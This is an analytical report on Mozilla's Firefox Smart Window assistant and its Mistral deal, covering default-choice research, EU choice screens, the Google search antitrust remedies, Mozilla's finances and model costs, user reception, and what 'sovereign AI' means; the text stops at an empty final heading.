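One group had to choose a search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group picked Bing, so the effort of changing a setting wasn't what kept most people on Google.

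A second group received an offer of $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. They could then switch back, but 46% of them were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked why, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

In a third group, most people were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose again without payment. A third of the Google users who had switched kept Bing, although almost nobody had picked it before trying it.

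A default therefore does more than save people a decision. It also keeps them from finding out whether they would like something else. Allcott and colleagues used their results to simulate several policies:

- **A choice screen in Chrome.** Bing would gain only 1.3 percentage points.
- **Bing as the default in every browser.** Bing would gain 39 points, but the average user would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people strongly prefer Google.
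- **Bing first, then a choice screen.** Google would lose 15 points, and users would on average be about as well off as before.

The simulations depend on the researchers' model of how people behave, and the participants were paid survey-takers who were better educated and richer than the average American. AI assistants may also differ from search engines. People often use more than one chatbot, and the Gemini app's rapid growth shows that new habits can still form.

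Smart Window asks people to choose a model before they have tried any, much like the choice that led only 1.2% of Google users to switch. The comparison isn't exact, because first-time users have no existing default in Smart Window. The menu's labels also make the choice depend less on famous names. Mozilla could help people make an informed choice by letting them use two models for a week each and then asking which they preferred.

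### Choice screens in Europe

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for the largest technology companies. Since March 2024, it has required Apple and Google to show people in the EU a screen where they choose a browser, instead of giving them Safari or Chrome by default. Studies of similar earlier measures reach very different conclusions.

Vasquez Duque finds that choice screens usually move the dominant company's market share by less than 2%. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues find in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (2026) that the DMA more than doubled Firefox use on iPhones and iPads. The table shows their results and the earlier ones Vasquez Duque reviews.

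| Measure | How it worked | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, EU, from 2010 | Microsoft asked users to choose a browser | Internet Explorer lost at most 2% |
| Android, EU, from 2020 | Google asked users to choose a search engine | Google lost less than 1 percentage point |
| Android, Russia | Google ended exclusive deals and offered a choice that included Yandex | Google lost more than 10 points |
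| Android, Turkey | Phone makers could change the default, with no choice screen | Google lost more than 10 points |
| iPhone and iPad, EU, from 2024 | Apple showed a browser choice to existing users | Firefox use rose 113% |
| Android, EU, from 2024 | Google showed a browser choice mainly on new devices | Firefox use rose 12% |

The last two rows measure something different from the others. A choice screen can help a small browser a lot while barely affecting a dominant one. Firefox has only 0.66% of mobile traffic worldwide, so it could double its use on iPhones without taking a noticeable share from Safari or Chrome. Vasquez Duque estimates that the DMA lowered Google Search's share by less than 1% and Chrome's by less than 2.5%.

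Akesson and colleagues compared daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others from 2022 to 2025. Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the authors, so it has an interest in the result. The data cover only Firefox, so they can't show which browsers lost users. But the contrast between Apple and Google is hard to explain without the choice screens, because the increase in Firefox use on Apple's devices was large and began as soon as the screens appeared.

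The design of the choice screen also seems to matter. In iOS 18.2, released in December 2024, Apple removed the "Not Now" button and began putting a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. The researchers' monthly estimates imply that the DMA's effect on Firefox use grew from about 64% in the eleventh month to 98% in the thirteenth. On most Android phones, Chrome kept its place on the home screen even after someone chose another browser.

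Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* counts six million choices of Firefox on these screens, or about one every ten seconds. Some of those people will have gone back to their old browser. Mozilla also says switching is still too difficult without a choice screen. For *2025 Easy Default Browser Settings on iOS and Windows* (2025), Mozilla researchers watched people try to change their default browser and concluded that neither Apple nor Microsoft had made switching easy enough to meet the DMA's requirements.

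These gains have done little for Mistral so far. The DMA's browser choice screens appear on phones and tablets, where Firefox doesn't have Smart Window. Windows has no such screen because the European Commission decided in 2024 not to apply the DMA's browser rules to Edge. The screens also let people choose a browser, not an AI model, so someone who picks Chrome on an iPhone still gets whichever AI features Google offers there.

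Turkey may be a more relevant case, because Google lost far more users there when phone makers were free to choose another default than it did when the EU asked people to choose for themselves. The Chinese phone maker Huawei made Yandex its default in Turkey, where Yandex was already well known. If AI follows the same pattern, Mistral would gain more from becoming the default in a popular product than from being one of the options in many menus.

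### The Google search case

The US government's case against Google is about search, but it will also affect how AI companies can buy access to browsers. In August 2024, a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine. Google paid browser makers, phone manufacturers and mobile networks $26.3 billion in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

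The judge, Amit Mehta, found that these agreements closed off about half of the search market to rivals. They also deprived other search engines of data on what people type and which results they open. Search engines use this data to improve, so Google's defaults helped it improve while its rivals fell further behind.

This finding supports Mozilla's claim that access to users can matter as much as quality, but the mechanism only partly applies to Smart Window. Mistral promises not to keep the requests it receives from Firefox, so it can't learn from them as a search engine would. Firefox can bring Mistral money and recognition, but not the user data that made search defaults so valuable to Google.

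#### What the court decided

In September 2025, Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome or to ban its payments for default placement. He ordered it to share some search data with competitors and to supply them with search results and advertisements. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) followed on 5 December and also set conditions for the payments:

- Agreements that make Google's search engine or AI product the default can last no more than a year.
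- Google can't pay a browser maker for one default on the condition that it also accepts another.
- Browser makers must remain free to promote other companies' search engines and AI products.

The judge included AI products so that Google couldn't use the same methods to dominate a new market. The judgment names Mozilla as an example of a browser maker that these rules cover.

Google could therefore pay Mozilla to make Gemini the default assistant in Firefox in the United States, but it couldn't make its search payments depend on that. It also couldn't stop Mozilla from promoting Mistral there, though the rules don't protect Mozilla's freedom to do so in France. The judgment defines an AI product broadly enough to include an assistant built into a browser. It is less clear whether the definition also covers a model that Google only supplies to another company's assistant, as it does for Smart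 Window.

Mehta accepted that banning payments could increase competition, but he rejected a ban because it might harm the companies that receive the money, including Mozilla, which depends heavily on Google for its income. He also thought that AI companies were in a better financial position to compete with Google than traditional search engines had been. But he acknowledged that without a ban, "distributors will be incentivized to stick with Google because it can pay more", and said he might reconsider if competition did not recover.

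#### The appeals

Google and the government have both appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" its search engine because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Allcott and colleagues' experiment partly supports this argument, since most people preferred Google, but it also suggests that some of them would have liked Bing if they had tried it.

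The government wants the appeals court to order Mehta to reconsider the payment ban. It warns that new AI products could threaten Google's dominance, but that this opportunity may pass if Google can keep buying defaults with its search profits. The states that joined the case also want a ban. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, they argue that Google is otherwise "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

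In the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), eight scholars argue that Google will always be able to outbid a newcomer because a monopoly is worth more to its owner than a share of a competitive market is to anyone else. They think AI companies face the same obstacle as search engines. They propose a compromise called "Pay for Half", which would let Google pay to be the default on only some devices. This would leave the rest open to competitors while browser makers kept part of their income.

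The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but as of late May Google did not yet have to share any data because officials were still working out the terms, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since complained the government's plans for carrying out the remedies go beyond what the judge intended.

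Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A ruling is therefore unlikely before 2027. Until then, Google can keep paying for defaults under the one-year limit.

### When integration helps users

A company that makes both the browser and the model can design them to work together. It can train the model on the browser's tools and fix faults without waiting for a supplier. It may also be able to offer a better model for free, because its other income can cover the cost. Mozilla has to fit Smart Window around models that other companies designed.

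Mozilla argues that building in a single model can restrict flexibility and concentrate data with one company. Both are disadvantages, but people may reasonably accept them for an assistant that works better. Smart Window's alternative has its own disadvantage, since users have to trust several companies with their data instead of one.

It isn't clear that a built-in assistant attracts people to a browser. According to StatCounter, Edge's desktop share fell from 11.73% to 10.37% in September 2025, although Microsoft was promoting Copilot in the browser. Cloudflare measured a gain of 1.4 percentage points in Edge's share of desktop traffic over the following year. Neither change is strong evidence about Copilot, because many people use Edge on computers that their employers set up. Edge's share of all traffic fell by about a third every weekend in the summer of 2026.

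### Could Firefox change the market?

Firefox has too few users to change the market through numbers alone. If one in ten of its desktop users adopted Smart Window and a third of those chose Mistral, they would account for about 0.25% of desktop web traffic, by Cloudflare's figures. The share would be lower if Smart Window were not available everywhere.

A small browser can still influence larger ones. Firefox won roughly 30% of the browser market by 2009 with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, and Microsoft resumed serious work on Internet Explorer partly in response. Vasquez Duque notes that Internet Explorer lost users worldwide, including in countries without a choice screen. Many people will evidently leave a default for something clearly better, as Firefox was, but Mistral Small 4 is not noticeably better than the other models in Smart Window.

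The clearest sign of a wider effect would be Google, Microsoft or Apple letting people replace the model in its own browser's assistant. It would also be significant if Mozilla kept promoting Mistral after receiving a better offer from Google, or if Mozilla added other small developers' models to Smart Window because they did well in its tests.

Mozilla could provide some evidence much sooner by publishing how many Smart Window users choose each model and how many still use it a month later. If most people who try Mistral keep it after using the alternatives, that will show that limited access was part of Mistral's problem. If users choose whichever model Mozilla recommends, a browser maker will still be deciding which AI company succeeds, but it will be Mozilla instead of Google.

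## What does Mozilla stand to gain?

Mozilla gets most of its money from Google and wants other sources of income. An AI assistant might become one. But Mozilla pays whenever someone uses the assistant, and the assistant may also answer questions that people would otherwise have typed into Google.

### Mozilla's finances

Mozilla reported $658.5 million in Firefox-related income for 2024 in *State of Mozilla 2025*, the annual report that accompanies its audited accounts for that year. In a strategy paper for 2026 to 2028, Mozilla (2025) estimated that search brought in about 85% of the Mozilla Corporation's revenue. These figures imply roughly $560 million a year from search.

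| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Firefox-related income, 2024 | $658.5 million |
| Income from sources other than search, all Mozilla organisations, 2025 | About $90 million |
| Planned spending, all Mozilla organisations, 2026 | About $650 million |
| Part of that spending meant for "trustworthy, open source AI" | About 20%, or $130 million |
| Financial reserves | About $1.4 billion |

Most of the search money comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, called Google "our biggest source of revenue" in Axios' *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age* (2025), and said Mozilla was also one of Google's biggest critics.

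In August 2026, Mozilla told the appeals court in the Google search case that a ban on such payments could force it out of the browser market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026). Mozilla cited its own research suggesting that its revenue would fall sharply if Bing replaced Google. Mozilla has an interest in making that argument, but its accounts support it. If Mozilla had no income at all, its reserves would cover a little over two years of planned spending. It could survive for a while without Google's money, but it couldn't keep developing Firefox at the present scale.

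### Searches lost and income gained

Search engines typically pay browser makers a share of the advertising revenue from the searches that browsers send them. When someone gets an answer from Smart Window without searching, Mozilla receives no such revenue and has to pay for the model.

Mozilla expects to lose many of these searches anyway. "Search is collapsing as people turn to generative AI", Mozilla wrote in its strategy paper, predicting a sharp decline in search advertising. If that is right, people who don't ask Smart Window will ask ChatGPT or Gemini, and Mozilla will earn nothing from those questions either. Its own assistant at least gives Mozilla a chance to earn something.

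Smart Window protects part of Mozilla's search income because it still sends ordinary searches to the user's search engine. The arrangement with Exa probably reduces that income. The assistant's web searches used to open a normal results page, but Exa supplies results without one, which leaves Google nowhere to show ads. Mozilla has not said whether Google paid it for searches that the assistant started.

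Mozilla has named several ways to replace the money but has not chosen one for Smart Window. In its strategy paper, it suggests subscriptions, products for businesses and "partnerships to monetize AI features". While Smart Window was in development, Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, said Mozilla didn't yet know how it would earn money from the feature and mentioned a subscription as one possibility.

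Anthony Enzor-DeMeo spoke to The Verge about Mozilla's business when he became chief executive in December 2025. *New Mozilla CEO*, a blog post that collects reactions to his appointment, reproduces part of the interview. He wanted Mozilla to depend less on Google, but not necessarily less on the browser. He seemed to favour a mix of subscriptions, advertising and perhaps a few of what The Verge called "search and AI placement deals".

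In a placement deal, an AI company would pay for a position in Firefox, much as Google pays to be the default search engine. Mistral may or may not be paying for one. In the same interview, Enzor-DeMeo said of Mozilla's planned choice of models, "We’re not incentivized to push one model or the other." That would no longer be true if Mozilla accepted money to recommend Mistral. He also promised "transparent monetization" in the statement Mozilla published on his first day. Mozilla could easily keep that promise by disclosing whether Mistral pays for its place.

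### What Mistral Small 4 might cost

At the end of August 2026, Mistral charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for Mistral Small 4, according to Mistral AI's *Pricing*. Mozilla's actual terms are undisclosed, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

Suppose an ordinary request contains 5,000 tokens of input, half for a web page of about 10,000 characters and half for the question, Mozilla's instructions and other context. The reply has 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words. The sneaker comparison, with its three passes, needs much more input.

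| | Question about one page | Sneaker comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, all passes | 5,000 | 23,500 |
| Output tokens, all passes | 300 | 800 |
| Cost of one request | $0.0009 | $0.004 |
| Ten requests a day for a year | $3.39 | $14.62 |

Firefox earns so little per person that even a tenth of a cent per question can add up. Mozilla counts about 200 million monthly Firefox users in its annual report, which works out at $3.29 of income per user in 2024. (The strategy paper gives 145 million users, which would make it $4.54.) Over a year, someone who asks ten ordinary questions a day would cost about as much as Firefox earns from an average user, while someone who asks one a day would cost 34 cents.

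The comparison is rough because advertisers pay more to reach people in some countries than in others, and Mozilla probably earns more from users in the United States than its worldwide average. Still, the comparison shows why Mozilla limits daily chats. Answering ten ordinary questions a day for each of a million people would cost about $3.4 million a year, which Mozilla can afford. For ten million people, it would cost $34 million, more than a third of Mozilla's income from sources other than search.

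The sum also leaves out some potentially large expenses. Mistral charges 3 cents per search for its own web search tool, over thirty times the cost of the ordinary request. Exa may charge Mozilla much less, but a web search could easily cost more than the model that reads the results. Mozilla also has to pay for creating Memories, naming chats and suggesting questions. If Mozilla used Mistral's reasoning setting, 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning would more than double the cost of the ordinary request. Mistral's business service, with control over the region where it processes data, costs 75% more than the list price for the models it covers.

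Mozilla could also reduce the bill by negotiating a discount, as large customers often do, or by running the open weights on a cheaper host. It saves a lot by using a small model, since the ordinary request would cost just over ten times as much on Mistral Medium 3.5.

A subscription could cover these costs even if few people bought one. At a hypothetical $5 a month, each subscription would cover the ordinary questions of about 17 people. But Mozilla would have to persuade people to pay for models that companies such as Google offer free in their own products.

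### Enzor-DeMeo's strategy

Enzor-DeMeo wrote in his first statement that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser" and remain the centre of a broader set of products. He also wrote that AI should always be a choice, "something people can easily turn off".

Much of the plan predates him. In its strategy paper, written in June 2025, Mozilla set a "double bottom line" of advancing its mission and succeeding in the market. The financial target is to increase income from sources other than search by 20% a year, which would raise that income from about $90 million in 2025 to about $156 million in 2028. That would still be far less than Mozilla now earns from search.

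Mozilla's mission target was for every organisation in the group to have at least one flagship AI product. OMG! Ubuntu (2025) took this to mean that Mozilla would judge its products by how much AI they contained and how much money the AI brought in. The first claim is a fair reading of the June paper, but the second goes too far because the financial target also counts income unrelated to AI, such as VPN subscriptions. Mozilla has since relaxed the mission target. In the annual report, it asks that products offer useful, trustworthy AI "or 'no AI at all'".

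The $130 million for open-source AI covers Firefox as well as investments in start-ups, tools for developers, grants and fellowships. Mozilla.ai, one of Mozilla's companies, is building software that helps developers combine open models. Mozilla's venture fund also holds a stake in Hugging Face, the main site for sharing those models.

Mozilla doesn't train large language models itself. Varma said in heise online's *Head of Firefox* that Mozilla had no plans to, and that very few companies could afford it. Mozilla therefore depends on others to keep publishing good models. In its strategy paper, it listed as a threat that large technology companies and Chinese developers might stop doing so, which could make its strategy "obsolete".

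Mistral is most useful to Mozilla as an open-weight supplier for Smart Window from outside both the United States and China. Mozilla had noted growing demand for alternatives to American technology companies, especially in Europe, and concluded that it needed "a stronger non-US presence". A French model gives it something to offer people who want such alternatives. Surman named Mistral as a possible choice for the new browser mode in November 2025, ten months before the announcement.

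#### The partnership with Mila

On 26 March 2026, Mozilla announced a partnership with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Mila (2026) describes the partnership as Mozilla's first with a major AI research lab. The two plan to develop open-source AI that governments, companies and developers can use without depending on closed systems. Their first project includes ways for AI agents to remember things about a user privately.

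That research could help Smart Window if it let Firefox create Memories on the user's computer instead of on a Mozilla server. But neither organisation promised to use the results in Firefox, and their announcement includes no budget or timetable.

### Objections and AI controls

Enzor-DeMeo's promise that people could easily turn AI off worried some users more than it reassured them. OMG! Ubuntu (2025) concluded that Firefox would have AI on by default, and asked whether "easily" would mean one button or a search through menus and hidden settings. It also pointed out that if Mozilla needs income from AI, it has a reason to make the features hard to avoid.

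Hidden settings were a problem at the time. In the comments on *New Mozilla CEO*, one reader explained how to disable AI in Firefox by changing eleven entries in about:config, a technical page that most people never open. Other readers discussed leaving for browsers such as Vivaldi, Zen or Waterfox.

Enzor-DeMeo made matters worse when he told The Verge that preventing ad blockers from working in Firefox might bring in another $150 million, but that he didn't want to do it because it felt "off-mission". Some readers were alarmed that he had an estimate at all. Good ad blocking is one of the main reasons people give for staying with Firefox, so even a rejected plan damaged their trust.

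Mozilla answered the complaint about settings in February 2026, when Firefox 148 added an AI controls page. Users can turn off individual features there, such as translations, link previews and suggested tab groups. A single switch blocks all of them, along with any AI features added later. Mozilla said in September that the switch also blocks pop-ups advertising these features. Varma told TechRadar that Mozilla deliberately released the controls before Smart Window.

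The switch solves the practical problem but doesn't satisfy people who think AI should stay off until they ask for it. Smart Window comes closer to that standard because people have to choose to open it and set it up.

### How many people use or block AI?

Few Firefox users block AI or seem to seek it out. Enzor-DeMeo told CNET that 1% of users had turned on the switch that blocks all AI features and another 3% had disabled particular ones, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Varma told Fast Company Middle East that only 5% had tried the chatbot sidebar.

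If Firefox has 200 million users, 1% is two million people, which is a lot to annoy. The other 99% don't necessarily approve. Many people never open a browser's settings, and some will ignore features they dislike. Others may have left Firefox and no longer appear in the figures.

The 5% is also hard to interpret, because people who like AI may not need a sidebar for it when they can open ChatGPT in an ordinary tab. Neither executive gave a usage figure for Smart Window, so its popularity is unknown.

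### What reviewers found

Two detailed reviews of the beta reached different conclusions. In March, OMG! Ubuntu's reviewer asked Smart Window about the site they had run since 2009, so that they could easily spot mistakes. The answers mostly rephrased Google's results page and added confident inferences that "often lacked substance". The sidebar also kept reopening after the reviewer closed it, and Smart Window barely worked on Linux.

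The reviewer then asked each model where it was running. Gemini wouldn't answer, Qwen named Alibaba's servers, and gpt-oss named OpenAI's. The reviewer was rightly unsure whether to believe the answers, because a model usually can't tell whose computers it is running on.

Rudra reviewed the beta for It's FOSS about two months later and was more impressed. Smart Window worked on his Linux computer. It took some time to respond to one request, but its answers and suggested follow-up questions were relevant. He noticed no major errors in its detailed summary of one of his own articles. He concluded that Mozilla had mostly kept its promise to make the feature optional, though he prefers to block AI in Firefox "on most days".

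The tasks may explain much of the difference. To summarise an article, the model only has to condense a text it has been given. A page of search results contains only short extracts from many sites, so a model that relies on them has little information to use. Mozilla also had two more months to improve the software. By September, it had replaced the search method that OMG! Ubuntu criticised, so that complaint may no longer apply.

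Neither review covers Mistral Small 4. In his September article on the deal, Rudra recommended Smart Window to people who want help with research "without the headache of setting one up manually". That reason applies to any of Smart Window's models, and he did not report a new test with Mistral's.

### Is Mozilla spending its money well?

Critics argue that Mozilla is spending scarce money to imitate richer companies. OMG! Ubuntu pointed out in December 2025 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity had their own models and infrastructure, while Mozilla would have to offer a limited selection of other companies' AI. It warned that if this failed to attract new users and drove away existing ones, Firefox might not survive as an alternative to browsers built on Google's code. In its March review, the site predicted that AI would not reverse Firefox's decline.

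Critics of Mozilla's AI spending have a reasonable case. Mozilla planned to spend more on open-source AI in 2026 than all its organisations combined earned from sources other than search in 2025. That money could have paid for work on speed, website compatibility or the mobile browser. But Mozilla still assigned about 80% of its spending to core products such as Firefox and the email program Thunderbird, so it hasn't abandoned them for AI.

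Mozilla replies that leaving AI out of its browser would be riskier. In its strategy paper, it predicts that AI products "will replace traditional browsers" and lists faster-moving rivals as a threat. In a post introducing the annual report, Mozilla acknowledged that some of its users hate AI, but argued that large companies were racing to control it. On this view, a browser without AI would gradually lose users, and Mozilla would lose its influence over how the technology develops.

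The prediction about browsers is speculative. Many people use AI every day and still read web pages in an ordinary browser, and a Firefox without AI might attract people who are tired of AI in other products. Varma described the audience more modestly than the strategy paper does, saying in Thurrott's *Ajit Varma on the Future of Firefox and the Open Web* that Smart Window "targets AI explorers" and that Mozilla would build on whichever features people liked most.

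Smart Window is easy to defend as an experiment for those users, because Mozilla can afford to run a small model for a limited beta and people who dislike AI can ignore it. Mozilla's argument about money is stronger than its argument about demand, because depending on one company, Google, for most of its income is dangerous. But Smart Window doesn't reduce that dependence yet. Unless it brings in revenue or keeps people from leaving Firefox, Mozilla will lose more money on it as more people use it, and will have to cover the loss largely with Google's payments.

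## What does Mistral gain, and does the deal make AI more sovereign?

Mistral sells mainly to large organisations, so Firefox is useful to it chiefly as a way to reach ordinary people. In the joint announcement, Mistral also promises to put "sovereign AI in everyone's hands". That promise is hard to judge, partly because "sovereign AI" has several meanings and neither company has said publicly whose computers run the model.

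### Mistral's business in 2026

In early 2026, Arthur Mensch told the *Financial Times* that Mistral's annualized revenue had risen from $20 million to more than $400 million in a year, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Annualized revenue projects recent income over twelve months, so a fast-growing company will have earned less than that in the past year. Mistral aimed to reach $1 billion by the end of 2026.

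Much of the growth seems to have come before autumn 2025. Maddyness, a French start-up news site, reports that Mistral had €300 million (about $350 million) in annual recurring revenue that September. If the two figures are comparable, revenue rose by only about 15% over the following months, and Mistral needed to grow much faster to meet its target.

Investors evidently expect Mistral to grow. In September 2026, eight days before the Mozilla announcement, news broke that Mistral had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, roughly 60 times its revenue run rate at the start of the year. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics led the round, and the co-leads included the Scaleup Europe Fund. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes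 that fund as the European Commission's.

Mistral counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. It licenses models to them and sells them a business version of its chat assistant. It was already selling subscriptions to consumers before the Firefox deal.

### Earlier routes to consumers

Mistral renamed its chat app from Le Chat to Vibe in 2026. Tech Jack Solutions describes Vibe as an agent platform for businesses, and Mistral calls it an "AI agent for long-horizon work" on its website. Vibe still includes chat, but Mistral no longer markets it mainly as a rival to ChatGPT for everyday questions. The Mozilla deal may partly make up for that change, since Smart Window is aimed at people who want help with ordinary browsing.

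Other companies already offered Mistral's models to the public:

- **Duck.ai.** The search company DuckDuckGo runs this free chat service. DuckDuckGo's *What AI chat models are available?* lists Mistral Small 4 beside five other free models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.
- **Brave.** This browser's assistant, Leo, had a Mistral model as its default in 2024.
- **Firefox on the iPhone.** Since September 2025, Mozilla has used an older Mistral Small model in Shake to Summarize.
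- **The Firefox sidebar.** People can open Le Chat there, though they have to choose it from a list of four chatbots.

Anyone with Firefox could open Duck.ai in a tab and use Mistral Small 4 for free. Smart Window adds access to open tabs and browsing history, which a chatbot on a website doesn't have. It also shows Mistral's name to people who might never have looked for it, whereas someone who shakes an iPhone to get a summary has little reason to wonder which company made the model.

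### How many people could the deal reach?

Neither company has published how many people use Smart Window or how many of them choose Mistral. A rough estimate can start from the number of desktop Firefox users in the three beta countries.

The available country figures are old. Mozilla's *Public Data Report 2018* gives 38.2 million monthly users in the United States and 13.6 million in France. It has no figure for Canada, so the estimate below assumes 12% of the American total, roughly the ratio of the two populations.

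Firefox has shrunk since then. It had about 293 million desktop users worldwide in March 2018 (TechSpot, *Mozilla shares data on how Firefox users are using its browser*) and about 244 million at the end of that year (PC Gamer, *Firefox has lost 46M users over the last three years*). Mozilla's recent totals are about 200 million (*Découvrez Firefox Enterprise*) and more than 210 million (Mozilla's page for advertisers). Mozilla (2026) notes that its public count now combines mobile and desktop, so these totals probably include phones, which would make the desktop total lower.

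The low case divides the 145 million users in Mozilla's strategy paper by 293 million, which gives 49% of the 2018 level. The high case divides 200 million by 244 million, which gives 82%. Both cases assume that Firefox lost users at the same rate in every country. The middle case is the midpoint between them.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox users, United States | 18.9 million | 25.1 million | 31.3 million | 2018 figure, scaled |
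| Firefox users, France | 6.7 million | 8.9 million | 11.1 million | 2018 figure, scaled |
| Firefox users, Canada | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 3.8 million | Assumed: 12% of US figure |
| All three countries | 27.9 million | 37.0 million | 46.2 million | Sum |
| Share who turn on Smart Window | 1% | 5% | 10% | Assumed |
| Smart Window users | 279,000 | 1.85 million | 4.6 million | Product |
| Share of those who pick Mistral | 20% | One third | 60% | Assumed |
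| **People using Mistral in Firefox** | **56,000** | **620,000** | **2.8 million** | Product |

The two assumed shares matter far more than the user numbers. The 5% is the share of Firefox users who had tried the chatbot sidebar. Smart Window could do worse, because it requires an account and some setup, or better, because Mozilla promotes it heavily. The one third assumes an even split between three models.

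The 60% figure allows for some users choosing Mistral because it is recommended. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Firefox lance son assistant IA en français, une première en Europe* that Mistral's model became the recommended option in the United States and Canada. Mozilla's English announcement calls it only "a new AI model" there, though it also mentions that Mozilla is free to recommend Mistral. If the menu does label Mistral as recommended, an even split probably understates its share.

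Mozilla counts copies of Firefox rather than people, so someone with a laptop and an office computer may be counted twice. Many people who turn on Smart Window will try it once or twice and stop.

Including Germany would enlarge the audience considerably. Germany had 26.5 million Firefox users in 2018, almost twice as many as France, and the same scaling gives 13 to 22 million today. If Germans adopted Smart Window and Mistral at the same rates, the middle estimate would rise to about 900,000.

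#### What those users are worth

Even in the high case, Firefox would bring Mistral little money. At Mistral's list prices, ten ordinary questions a day cost about $3.39 per person a year. That would be $2.1 million for 620,000 people, or about half a percent of the revenue run rate Mensch gave in early 2026, and about $9 million for 2.8 million people, or a little over 2%. Web searches and longer tasks would raise these totals, but few people ask an assistant ten questions every day. Mistral might also get less, or nothing, if another company hosts the model, since the licence lets anyone run it without paying Mistral.

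Mistral probably gains more from recognition. It can show a ministry or a bank that an established browser offers its model to the public, and some people who see the name in Firefox may later ask for it at work. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure.

### What "sovereign AI" can mean

People use "sovereign AI" to mean at least five things: that the developer is based in their own country or region, that the weights are open, that inference runs on local computers, that the companies involved are subject only to local law, or that the user or institution controls the finished product. A service can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

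For a user in France who selects Mistral Small 4, the results are mixed:

| Condition | What the deal provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European developer | Mistral is a Paris company | Met |
| Open weights | Anyone can download and run the model | Met, as it already was with gpt-oss-120b |
| Inference in Europe | Neither company has disclosed the location | Unknown |
| Only European law applies | Every request passes through Mozilla, an American company | Not met |
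| Control of the product | Mozilla chooses the models, writes the instructions and sets the limits | Not met |

The first condition is the only one the deal clearly changed. Even that one is complicated, because Mistral's shareholders include the American investment firm a16z, the chip maker Nvidia and now Samsung. Foreign shareholders don't necessarily control a company, and Mistral still answers to French law. But a European government worried about a future sale of Mistral would want to know who holds the voting rights.

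Open weights give some protection against such a sale, but only for models Mistral has already published. Mensch told Fortune (2025) that the company shares its weights and many of its findings but keeps "some trade secrets". Mistral also sells closed models.

The deal falls shortest on control of the product. A French user can switch models but can't keep Mistral Small 4 in the menu if Mozilla drops it, as Mozilla seems to have done with OpenAI's model.

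"Sovereign AI in everyone's hands" can't mean domestic AI for everyone in the estimate, since about three quarters of them live in the United States or Canada. For Americans, Mistral's model is foreign and replaced a domestic one. Canadians get a European alternative to the American and Chinese models, which may appeal to those who want to rely less on the United States.

In its September funding announcement, Mistral defines sovereignty as control over four things: data that stays inside the organisation, models it can customise, private and predictable computing, and systems it can fully audit. A bank that runs Mistral's software in its own data centre could have all four. A Smart Window user who picks Mistral from the menu has none, because the prompt leaves the computer, the user can't adjust the model, Mozilla limits daily chats, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the servers.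 In the Mozilla announcement, Mistral instead offers consumers technology "rooted in user control, transparency and open innovation", which is a much looser standard.

### Where does the model run?

Neither announcement names the company that hosts Mistral Small 4 for Smart Window or the country where the model runs. The main possibilities are Mistral's own service, a large American cloud company, or servers that Mozilla rents and manages itself.

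Mozilla probably doesn't run the model itself. In *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* (2025), an engineer who worked on the server side of Smart Window describes the job as building a bridge between Firefox and "external AI providers". That was about nine months before the Mistral deal, but nothing suggests that Mozilla has changed the design since.

Some evidence suggests that Google hosts models for Smart Window. When Mozilla chose a model for Shake to Summarize, it tested every candidate, including Mistral's, on Vertex AI, Google's service for running models in its cloud. In Firefox test data from the spring, Mozilla also gives Alibaba's Qwen model a name ending in "-maas" ("model as a service"), which Google Cloud uses for other companies' models that it hosts. If Smart Window gets Qwen from Google, the model was wrong to name Alibaba's servers when it answered OMG! Ubuntu's reviewer.

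For Mistral Small 4, however, two weak clues suggest that Mistral is perhaps the most likely host, though this is a guess. Mistral's undated guide to Vertex AI lists an older Mistral Small model but not this one. In the September announcement, Mistral also includes itself among the partners that agree to keep no data, which would be an odd promise if it never received any.

Even a Mistral service needn't run in Europe. Mistral is spending €1.2 billion on data centres in Sweden to offer computing that doesn't depend on American providers, according to The Decoder. But it may serve North American users from somewhere closer. The companies could also use different hosts for different countries.

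The Mozilla proxy also needs a host. Mozilla's list of service providers, last updated in December 2025, includes Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud for hosting. It doesn't link either company to Smart Window, but a request from Paris to a French model may well pass through an American company's data centre.

It would not be difficult for Mozilla to disclose who hosts the models, since it could add a line to its help page about them. DuckDuckGo tells Duck.ai users that Tinfoil, a specialist in protected hardware, hosts two of the service's open-weight models.

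### How far US law reaches

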